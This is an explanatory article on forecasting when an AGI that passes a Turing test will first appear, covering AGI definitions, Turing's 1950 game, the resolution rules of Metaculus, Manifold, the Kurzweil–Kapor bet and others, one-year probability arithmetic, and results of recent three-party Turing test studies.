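# Forecasting whether human-level AI that passes a Turing test will appear within a given year

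## What the question asks and why it is asked of a single year

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many writers call human-level AI, is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Forecasters have combined the two ideas by asking whether an AGI, shown to be human-level by passing a Turing test, will first appear within a given calendar year. In December 2026, the natural year to ask about is 2027.

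The answer depends heavily on the wording, even when the event is much less vague than AGI. The 2026 forecasting contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten included a question on whether an AI-made song would reach a top 20 before 2027. One reader wondered whether a song would count if people had edited the words or had used AI only for the backing tracks, and put the probability anywhere between 5% and 80% depending on the judging criteria.

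### Definitions of AGI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a short history of the term. An early definition, from 1997 writing on international security, covered systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that industry or the military could use wherever they would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale of five levels instead of a single threshold. The lowest level, "Emerging", requires a system only to match unskilled humans.

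The best-known definition is probably the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must outperform people, not just equal them, though not at every kind of work. Only economically valuable work counts, so a system that wrote no poetry could qualify. The wording doesn't exclude manual work or require a conversation with a judge.

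Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). He defines AGI much more strictly. In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said it must have every cognitive capability that humans have, "and I mean all". It should be able to come up with a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, not just solve a hard problem in physics. He called the ability to learn in any domain almost a defining feature, and he also included physical intelligence, such as athletes show. He thought AGI by that definition was five to ten years away.

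Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a system a superintelligence. Hassabis answered that individual humans have done all these things, so they lie within the human range. They disagree about which human the machine has to match. A typical adult has never founded a branch of physics, so a forecaster who sets the standard at a typical adult will expect AGI much sooner than one who sets it at Einstein.

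Breadth and level of ability are separate, which also causes confusion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made this point to George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. He therefore thinks AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, disagrees, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need.

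Other definitions fall in between. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, took AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He admitted that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. After trying one of Anthropic's newest models on tasks ranging from hacking a keyboard to writing a research paper, he judged it "almost" AGI.

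A forecasting question cannot be left to judgements like these, because somebody has to declare it a yes or a no. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the rules that decide how a question ends. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on one of the largest forecasting sites, uses these criteria in place of a definition. Manifold's copy of the question, which has the same title, repeats the criteria. They count a system as AGI if it is a single unified software system that can do everything on a list of tasks, each of which at least some humans can do. One of the tasks is to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify the machine. People who disagree about intelligence could still agree on whether a system has met the criteria, even though the list may describe intelligence poorly.

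So the choice of definition can move the date by a decade or more, even when people agree about the machines themselves. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of DeepMind, still held in late November that there is no universally agreed definition. The lack of one also limits how a forecaster can use claims by several executives in September 2026 that AGI is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined two of these claims, by the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, and found that neither man had named a definition or a test.

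### Turing's imitation game

The idea of settling the matter by a test goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game, because an answer would depend on how people happen to use the words.

In its first version, the game has three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C) sits in another and knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to mislead C, while B tries to help. A and B type their answers so that C can't judge by their voices. Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. Later in the paper he had a man play B, which is closer to the version people now have in mind, where a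 machine and a person both claim to be the human.

Turing liked the format because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity, while looks and physical strength play no part. In his sample questions, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and solves a chess problem. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player takes about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is too low by a hundred, as a person might.

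Turing also saw that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it played the game badly, just as a man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. A pass is therefore good evidence of human-level ability, but a failure proves little, because a system could meet OpenAI's definition by outperforming people at most paid work and still lose to a judge who notices that it is too quick or too well informed.

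Turing then made a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the forecast allows the interrogator to do clearly better than chance, as long as they misidentify the machine in at least three games out of ten.

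Turing offered the 70% figure as a prediction for around the year 2000, though people often quote it as the pass mark of the Turing test. In his description of the game, the standard is instead that the interrogator should go wrong as often with the machine as with the man. Whoever writes the resolution criteria has to decide how to turn either one into a workable rule, with a set length and number of judges.

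Passing the test is also a separate event from the development of an AGI. Alongside *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), Metaculus lists a question on the number of years between a machine passing one version of the test and the development of an AGI. That question would make no sense if the two events were the same. A forecaster who accepts the test as proof of human-level ability is accepting a convention, and should expect critics to reject the proof when a machine passes.

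### Why forecasters ask about one year at a time

Forecasters ask about a single year largely so that they can soon score their predictions and learn from them. They can score a forecast about 2027 in January 2028, instead of waiting decades as they would for one about 2050. Annual prediction lists and contests depend on this quick scoring, so the questions in the Astral Codex Ten contest end with phrases such as "in 2026" or "before 2027".

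Two kinds of website collect such forecasts. On a forecasting platform, users enter the probability of an outcome (from 0.1% to 99.9% on Metaculus), and the platform combines their entries into a community forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on the outcome, and the price of a contract is the implied probability, as Prediction Market Index explains. The two are easy to confuse, and Metaculus stresses in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market. Manifold is a prediction market, although its users trade with play money.

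Markets and public bets need a closing date so that the winners can be paid. The oldest well-known bet on this subject is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a machine to pass a Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who does not. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year an AI can pass a high-quality Turing test, cites the terms of that bet as one possible set of rules.

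Governments and firms also plan by the year. Alphabet's 2026 budget for AI infrastructure and related projects was about $205 billion, according to Mint, and the case for spending that much depends partly on how soon the systems will be able to do more. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its concern for safety and comes close to AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying that clause requires estimating the probability of success within two years, and the charter doesn't specify who would make the estimate.

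In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it works only when nothing dramatic happens in 2027, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. He is writing about superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, but the reasoning applies to AGI too. A planner who accepts it can use a one-year probability to decide roughly how much weight to give each case.

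Some predictions name a year but are too vague to score. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He may well be right, but no observation in January 2028 could show that he was wrong.

The calendar year also has a drawback, because its cutoff is arbitrary. Nothing in the technology changes on 31 December, yet if a machine passes its test on 3 January 2028, the 2027 question resolves as no. Delays in testing make this worse. The full title of the Metaculus question requires that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system, whereas the Manifold market depends on the year in which a capable system exists. If a laboratory built the machine in October 2027 but the test was not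 completed until the following spring, the two sites would record different years.

### By what date, within which year, or already

Forecasters answer three different questions about the arrival of AGI, and readers often take an answer to one for an answer to another:

- By what date will it have arrived?
- Within which year will it first arrive?
- Has it arrived already?

The answer to "by what date" is a cumulative probability, F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t, which never decreases as t gets later. When Metaculus shows a community forecast for a date as a lower quartile, median and upper quartile, these are the dates at which F reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

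The answer to "within which year" is a one-year probability, h. This is the probability that the event happens during the year, given that it has not happened before:

h = [F(t+1) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

The numerator is the probability that the event happens during the year. The denominator is the probability that it has not happened before the year begins. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster wrote down the cumulative probabilities in the second column below. The numbers are invented.

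| Year | F at the end of the year | Added during the year | One-year probability h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4 points | 4 / 100 = 4% |
| 2027 | 10% | 6 points | 6 / 96 = 6.25% |
| 2028 | 19% | 9 points | 9 / 90 = 10% |
| 2029 | 28% | 9 points | 9 / 81 = 11.1% |
| 2030 | 37% | 9 points | 9 / 72 = 12.5% |

From 2028 on, each year adds the same 9 points, but h keeps rising because those 9 points are a growing share of the probability that remains. If 2026 ends with no AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, her probability for 2027 is 6.25%. The 10% in the second column is higher because it includes the chance that AGI would arrive in 2026.

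A small h is compatible with a large F. If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI arriving in each year at 5%, assuming it hasn't arrived earlier, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same forecaster can therefore believe that AGI is very unlikely in 2027 but close to an even bet within a decade.

When the definition of AGI is loose, forecasters may be unsure whether it has already arrived, and their probability for a given year then depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some existing system already qualifies and, if none does, a 10% chance that one will appear in 2027. Her probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28%. Her probability that it *first* arrives in 2027 is only 8%. Someone who saw 28%, 20%, 10% and 8% in separate articles would think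 that four people disagreed, although all four figures follow from one person's beliefs. Strict resolution criteria remove most of this problem, because she can check whether any existing system has met them and replace her 20% with a yes or no before forecasting 2027.

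## Deciding what would count: what a Turing-test standard requires

Questions with similar titles can have very different criteria. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast of Metaculus users was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one. Both questions include a Turing test, so the three-year gap comes from the kind of test and the other requirements.

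### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor has the most detailed rules, which they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Kurzweil wins if a machine passes the test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The winner chooses the charity that receives the money.

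Turing had left most of the procedure open, so they had to write their own rules. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ray Kurzweil*), Kurzweil complained that the 1950 paper has only a few lines on how to run the test. He also thought fifteen minutes of questioning would not be enough, whereas Turing's own forecast assumed only five.

A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or send someone, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, the people who compete with the machine. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates (the computer and the three foils) by text message for two hours, so a single trial takes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 hours of interviews.

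All four candidates try to come across as human, and all are allowed to lie, for example by inventing a life story. Judges and foils must be "Humans" as the rules define the word, which excludes anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even if the machine is external. Today, this 2002 clause would stop a foil from asking a chatbot for help, and presumably stop a judge from running the transcript through an AI detector.

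The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils. It can meet one condition and fail the other, as in this invented example:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
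|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose judges 1 and 2 labelled the computer human. It has then fooled enough judges, but it fails because its median rank equals only foil C's and is below A's and B's. If judge 3 had swapped the ranks of the computer and foil B, the computer's median would have risen to 3 and B's dropped to 1, and the computer would have passed.

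A little arithmetic shows how strict this is. If each judge independently has a probability q of taking the computer for a human, the probability that at least two of the three do so is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

With q at 30%, the error rate in Turing's forecast, this comes to about 22%, and with q at 50% it is exactly 50%. Even a perfect imitation would meet the ranking condition only about half the time. If the judges cannot tell the computer from the foils, it is as likely as any of them to finish in the top two of the four. Ties count in its favour, which raises its chance somewhat above half.

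A session consists of at least three trials, but the two men did not specify how many the computer has to pass. With three trials and a 50% chance of passing each, a machine would have an 87.5% chance of success if it needed one pass, 50% if it needed two, and 12.5% if it needed all three. The committee will have to set the number, and its choice could affect the outcome more than a year of technical progress.

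A forecast about 2027 also depends on when the test is held. Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call a session before 2029 and choose the computer. However, Kurzweil or a committee member who calls an early session must find the money for it, and the foundation does not have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029. A machine that could pass in 2027 might therefore not be tested until 2029.

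### Three Metaculus questions

Matthew Barnett has written two Metaculus questions about Turing tests. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, simply asked whether Kurzweil would win the bet. In July 2022 Metaculus opened his question on when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which has criteria of its own. Each word in the phrase has a definition:

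- **Long:** the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed:** every judge and every foil has an expert's understanding of current AI and of the ways in which it fails.
- **Adversarial:** the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the foils do their best to show that they are human.

Barnett's criteria require much more formidable human participants than the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor does. Kurzweil and Kapor left the judges' expertise to the committee and told the human foils only to respond in as human a way as possible. Under Barnett's criteria, the judges and foils are on the same side, and they all lose if the AI passes.

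The pass mark is lower, however, because at least half of the judges need only rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils, the AI could pass even if those judges found four of the five people more convincing. The test can use any medium that allows conversation in natural language. The question resolves on the date someone publishes a credible report of a pass, provided that Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed and free of cheating and conflicts of interest.

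Metaculus' question on the "first general AI system" includes a Turing test as one of four conditions. Manifold's copy gives the full text:

1. The system can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text. The judges must ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans.
2. With suitable hardware and written instructions, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, without help.
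3. It answers at least 90% of questions correctly, on average, across the subjects of a well-known question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question or describe its progress while building the car. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, but people could disagree about whether a language model that leaves the car-building to a separate robot controller would qualify.

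This Turing test is vaguer than Barnett's in one way, because its criteria don't specify the number of judges or a pass mark. The system must pass "reliably", but one demonstration is enough if the administrators think the test was well designed.

The wording has changed over time. Manifold's version requires at least 75% in every subject of the question set as well as a 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of 15 March 2026, has only the 90% average. The newer criterion is a little easier to meet because a system can make up for one very weak subject with the others.

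The creator of a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, worried that a rigid model that could not develop new abilities for itself might satisfy even this list. The list also requires more than conversation, so the question would stay open if a system persuaded every judge but couldn't build the model car.

The "weakly general" question has an easier list. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, shows that the site originally used the name AGI for it. All the tasks had to be easy for a typical college-educated person:

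1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600.
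4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Originally the system could have no more than nine SAT exams in its training data. Metaculus later dropped that limit, which would have been hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

Forecasters disagree about which condition is the obstacle. The essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is the Turing test, because no other condition involves an opponent. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the demand for a unified system. The essay has the better argument about difficulty, since a judge, unlike an exam, can change the questions in response to the answers. But the trader's objection matters for dates, because laboratories have little commercial reason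 to make their best model learn an old video game under these limits, and the condition might go unmet simply because nobody has tried.

### When a contest or benchmark disappears

Several of these criteria refer to things that may not last. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, in a very different format, and no longer exists, so no system can win its silver medal. The "weakly general" question can still be resolved because it asks for a test *of the type* that would win the medal. Metaculus administrators have had to decide what type that was. They inferred an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts from earlier contests showed judges putting Winograd schemas to the chatbots.

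Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on 24 September and closed on 27 October, when Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous", meaning neither yes nor no. Metaculus gave the same resolution to *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, a question by the user Anthony about progress in a contest that year.

A question writer can prepare for this with a phrase such as "or comparable". The Winograd condition accepts comparable data sets, and the Ferrari condition accepts an equivalent kit (the current text links to an archived copy of the assembly guides). The knowledge and coding conditions each name one data set without such a phrase. They can still be judged as long as people can run the tests, even if laboratories stop reporting the results.

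The Long Bet depends on an organisation rather than a benchmark. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* accepts an equivalent test if Long Bets no longer exists, and leaves ambiguous cases to the moderators, who may cancel the market. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts only an announcement by the Long Now Foundation, regardless of the results of other Turing tests.

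### Samotsvety and the "high quality" test

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on shorter-term questions, adapted the Metaculus criteria for its own estimates. Under its definition, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who is in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and has access to experts on various topics. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the foils.

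The three pass marks give different chances of success to a machine that a judge cannot tell from a person. With five foils, such a machine is equally likely to finish in any of the six places in the judge's ranking. To satisfy that judge under Barnett's criteria, it must avoid last place, which has a probability of 5/6, or 83%. Under Samotsvety's, it must beat at least two foils, since one out of five is less than a third, and the probability falls to 4/6, or 67%. The Long Bet's requirement, applied to one judge and three foils, gives 2/4, or 50%. These are not the final chances of passing, because all three standards then combine the verdicts of several judges, but they show that Barnett's standard is the most forgiving.

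The draft rules for Manifold's market on a "high quality" Turing test give Barnett's criteria as a possible alternative to the Long Bet's terms, but do not specify which of the two pass marks applies. Manifold asks traders to comment on the draft. A system only has to be *capable* of passing, so one trader asked how anyone could know that current systems would not already pass. Another replied that no tests seemed to be planned.

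### Questions that need no test

Some questions about AGI depend only on what people announce. For instance, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. Resolving that question would not require anyone to agree with the claim or measure anything.

A government declaration can work in the same way. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare* (2025) set a deadline of 31 July 2026 and required a statement from an official source, such as a head of government, a minister or a spokesperson acting in an official capacity. The statement had to use the words "Artificial General Intelligence" or "AGI" and present the achievement as a formal announcement or a major claim. A passing remark that some system "could be AGI" would not count, nor would a claim to have built superintelligence if it used neither term.

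The official's country also mattered. The question would have resolved yes if an American official had announced that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but not if a French official had announced that the United States had. The RAND team told forecasters to consider the political incentives to make such a declaration as well as the technology, and noted that the question did not depend on whether experts agreed.

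This kind of criterion is easy to resolve because a newspaper archive can settle most cases. The drawback is that it measures the behaviour of companies and governments. A leader might declare AGI early for prestige, or a company might avoid the word for legal or commercial reasons.

The table sets the standards side by side.

| Standard | Length | Judges | Human foils | Pass mark | Extra conditions | What triggers a yes |
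|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Bet | 2 hours per interview | 3 | 3, strangers to the judges | Fools 2 of 3 judges; median rank at least equal to that of 2 of 3 foils | None | A pass in an official session by the end of 2029 |
| Metaculus, "long, informed, adversarial" | At least 2 hours | AI experts, any number | AI experts, any number | Half of judges rate it above at least 20% of foils | None | A credible published report of a pass |
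| Longterm Wiki's copy of the "general AI" question | 2 hours | Must ask hard questions, any number | Any number | Left to administrators | Model car, knowledge, coding, unified system | A demonstration, a developers' statement or a committee vote |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Not fixed | Reasonably well informed, as administrators read it | Not fixed | Loebner silver standard | Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, *Montezuma's Revenge*, unified system | A demonstration or a developers' statement |
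| Samotsvety | Not fixed | Try to unmask the AI | Top 5% in knowledge, with access to experts | Half of judges rate it above at least a third of foils | None | Someone develops a capable system |
| Manifold, "high quality" | Not fixed; both suggested models use 2 hours | Try to unmask the AI | Try to prove they are human | Still in draft | None | A capable system exists |
| Laboratory's claim about GPT-5 | No test | None | None | None | Within 30 days of release | OpenAI makes the claim |
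| RAND Forecasting Initiative | No test | None | None | None | Must use the term AGI | A government makes a formal declaration by the deadline |

### Capability, test and publication

Of these details, the choice of which event fixes the date probably has the largest effect on a one-year forecast. Suppose the machine that the laboratory builds in October 2027 can meet every condition in the table. The laboratory describes it publicly in November. Independent researchers run a Turing test in March 2028 and publish a successful result in April.

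By the standards of Samotsvety and Manifold's "high quality" market, the event would have happened in October 2027, because a capable system existed then. Barnett's question would resolve to April 2028, the date of the published report. The Long Bet would still be open, because the researchers did not hold an official session.

The two questions with longer lists would probably resolve to November 2027. Their titles mention a test, but their resolution date is set by the first public description of a system that later turns out to satisfy the criteria. A forecaster could therefore see no pass by New Year's Eve, assume the answer for 2027 was no, and learn in the spring that it was yes.

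The "capable" question can have a higher or lower probability for 2027 than the "tested" question. If the first capable system appears late in 2027, the capability question resolves as yes, but the test may not take place until the following year. If a system that already exists in December 2026 could pass, the capability question for 2027 should resolve as no, because the first capable system appeared earlier. A question about the first published pass could still resolve as yes if someone organised the test in 2027. This second case is particularly important for forecasters who think that present systems are close to passing or could already pass.

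Both longer Metaculus questions can also resolve without any test if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system can meet the criteria. This makes a yes considerably easier to reach, since no one has to recruit judges or buy test materials such as a model Ferrari. A general announcement that AGI has arrived is a weaker claim, however, because the speaker may not have specific tasks in mind. Several executives made such announcements in September 2026, and both questions were still open in late October.

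Someone also has to decide whether a statement is credible or a test was fair. For the "general AI" question, the author can form a committee with two AI experts of his choice, which decides by majority vote. The "weakly general" question has a similar vote for disputed cases. Site administrators rule on Barnett's question. In the Long Bet, the two opponents each control one of three seats, so the third member will probably decide if they disagree.

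Disputes are likely, judging by the bet's history. In 2014 some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from a pass, but he posted a transcript and found the program lacking. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a valid one, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?*

People who bet privately on one of these questions should also agree on what happens if the site edits the criteria, as Metaculus has done with both of its lists. One simple solution is to cancel the bet.

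### Does the test measure intelligence or deception?

A common objection to all of these tests is that they reward a machine for pretending to be human. They would fail a system that is too quick or too well informed, and also one whose developers have trained it to admit that it is AI. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a recent article in the journal *Science* that goes further, arguing that researchers should stop measuring progress by whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human.

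Kapor and Kurzweil knew their test required a machine to impersonate a human, and both had reasons for this. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) valued the test because a judge may ask about anything in human experience, real or imagined, and may connect one field with another. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since he thought these depended on recalling facts, but he did not expect one to match human imagination.

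His main argument was that a machine that learned from scanned books, as Kurzweil proposed, would never acquire the mostly tacit knowledge that people get from having bodies and emotions. People learn what things feel, smell and taste like by living among them, and emotion shapes what they can think. A smart judge determined to expose the machine would ask about these things.

Kapor also pointed to the field's record. In the 1980s, enthusiasts promised that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, would equal human specialists. Investors funded a boom in start-ups, many of which failed when the programs turned out to work only in narrow areas. He suspected that comparing the brain to a computer would come to seem as outdated as the older comparison to a telephone switchboard.

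Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed with Kapor about expert systems but said that future machines would work by pattern recognition, as he believed the brain does. He said they would also have bodies, real or virtual. He replied to the argument about consciousness that the test concerns only performance, so a machine needs a working model of itself and of other people, whether or not it feels anything. He found the argument about experience the most compelling, and answered that machines would learn from direct contact with people and from watching a great many human interactions online.

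He then conceded that a machine would have to *surpass* human intelligence to pass a valid test. An AI has a different history from a person, so it would have to defend an invented human history for hours, which is harder than defending a real one, even for humans. He was betting that a machine would do it.

Kapor and Kurzweil both thought that having to deceive the judge made the test harder for a machine. Kapor thought it would be too hard, while Kurzweil thought a sufficiently intelligent machine could do it. Neither claimed that every human-level system would pass, so the objection doesn't undermine their reasons for trusting a pass, just as it didn't undermine Turing's.

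Kapor expected the machine to fail because of what it "does not know and cannot know". If the judges instead caught it because it knew too much, he would win the money for a reason he had not given. Traders on Manifold's "high quality" market have discussed this case, and one recalled a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory over a machine that was obviously smarter than a person. The trader disagreed, because Kapor had written about how hard precise imitation would be and had never treated the test as a measure of cleverness alone.

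The trader is right about the rules, under which only the judges' verdicts count, not their reasons. Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules if they find them unfair or contrary to Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence, but both would have to agree, and Kapor has little incentive to agree if he is winning.

A very capable machine should be able to hide that it knows too much. It can hold back and take its time, as Turing's imaginary player did with its addition. To do this for two hours, it needs a good idea of what an ordinary person would know, which itself takes considerable intelligence. Samotsvety's criteria also reduce the problem, because if a foil can consult experts, an expert answer no longer gives the machine away, though an instant one still might.

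Honesty training is a more practical obstacle, because it depends more on what developers want than on what the technology can do. The same Manifold trader thought that no one would ever train an AI to lie well enough, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. That seems too strong, because the rules let Kurzweil select the computer for a session, and he could choose one that someone had adapted for the purpose. Another trader on the page linked to an experiment in which GPT-4.5 acted human for five minutes simply because researchers told it to. But two hours against well-prepared judges would be much harder, and a company that sells an honest assistant gains little by training an AI to pass as human.

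People who find the objection convincing usually prefer to test whether a machine can do certain work. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* rejected the Turing-test criteria in favour of a "drop-in remote worker", a system that could take over a remote job. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered Elon Musk a bet over a list of tasks, one of which was to convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's, but Musk did not respond. A machine could meet either standard without pretending to be human, but a forecaster who adopted one would no longer be answering the question about a Turing test.

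As a compromise, Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", because judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. This suits a group that wants a considered estimate of when AGI will arrive, but it works less well for a scored question about 2027, because two people who agree on every fact in January 2028 could still disagree about whether an AI had met the definition in spirit.

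## Checking how close present systems are to passing

Language models already pass five- and fifteen-minute Turing tests with ordinary judges. The evidence on whether one could pass a two-hour test with expert judges is mostly indirect.

### Early passes and two-party tests

The chatbot Eugene Goostman shows how much a result can depend on the format. At a University of Reading contest held at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, a third of the 30 judges took it for a human after five-minute conversations. The organisers announced a pass because this exceeded the 30% error rate in Turing's forecast, although judges who are right two times out of three are clearly doing better than guessing. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges an excuse for its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge.

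Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first studied language models using two-party tests, in which a judge talks to one candidate and decides whether it is human. In their first study, from 2023, they found that many different prompts worked moderately well with OpenAI's GPT-4. In their second, from 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time.

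These percentages are hard to interpret because a judge in a two-party test can call almost everyone human. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two candidates is a person and can compare them directly. Judges in this format detected older language models more than 90% of the time.

### The three-party study

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results of 1,023 five-minute games. The first results appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and *PNAS* published the full study, with an additional experiment, in May 2026.

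In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then picked the one that seemed human. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who earned course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person being judged. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so typing speed revealed little about which one was the machine. The typical conversation was only eight messages long.

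Jones and Bergen tested two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with and without a prompt describing a persona. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, with the number of games in brackets. The last column shows results from the additional experiment.

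| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% (150) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% | 56% (151) |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% | – |
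| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% | 17% (95) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% | – |

### What a score of 50% or more means

In a three-party test, a judge who can't tell the two candidates apart has to guess, and will pick the machine as the human half the time on average. The reference point is therefore a win rate of 50%, and a higher score needs an explanation other than guessing.

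Suppose judges correctly recognise the person in a share d of the games, mistake the machine for the person because something misleads them in a share m, and guess in the rest. The machine's win rate w is then

w = m + ½(1 − d − m) = ½ + ½(m − d)

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of games. If judges guess at random when the conversation gives them no clue, something in the conversations must have pointed them towards the wrong candidate in at least 46% of games, with random guesses in the other 54% accounting for the remaining 27%. The share of misleading conversations must be higher still if some judges saw through the model.

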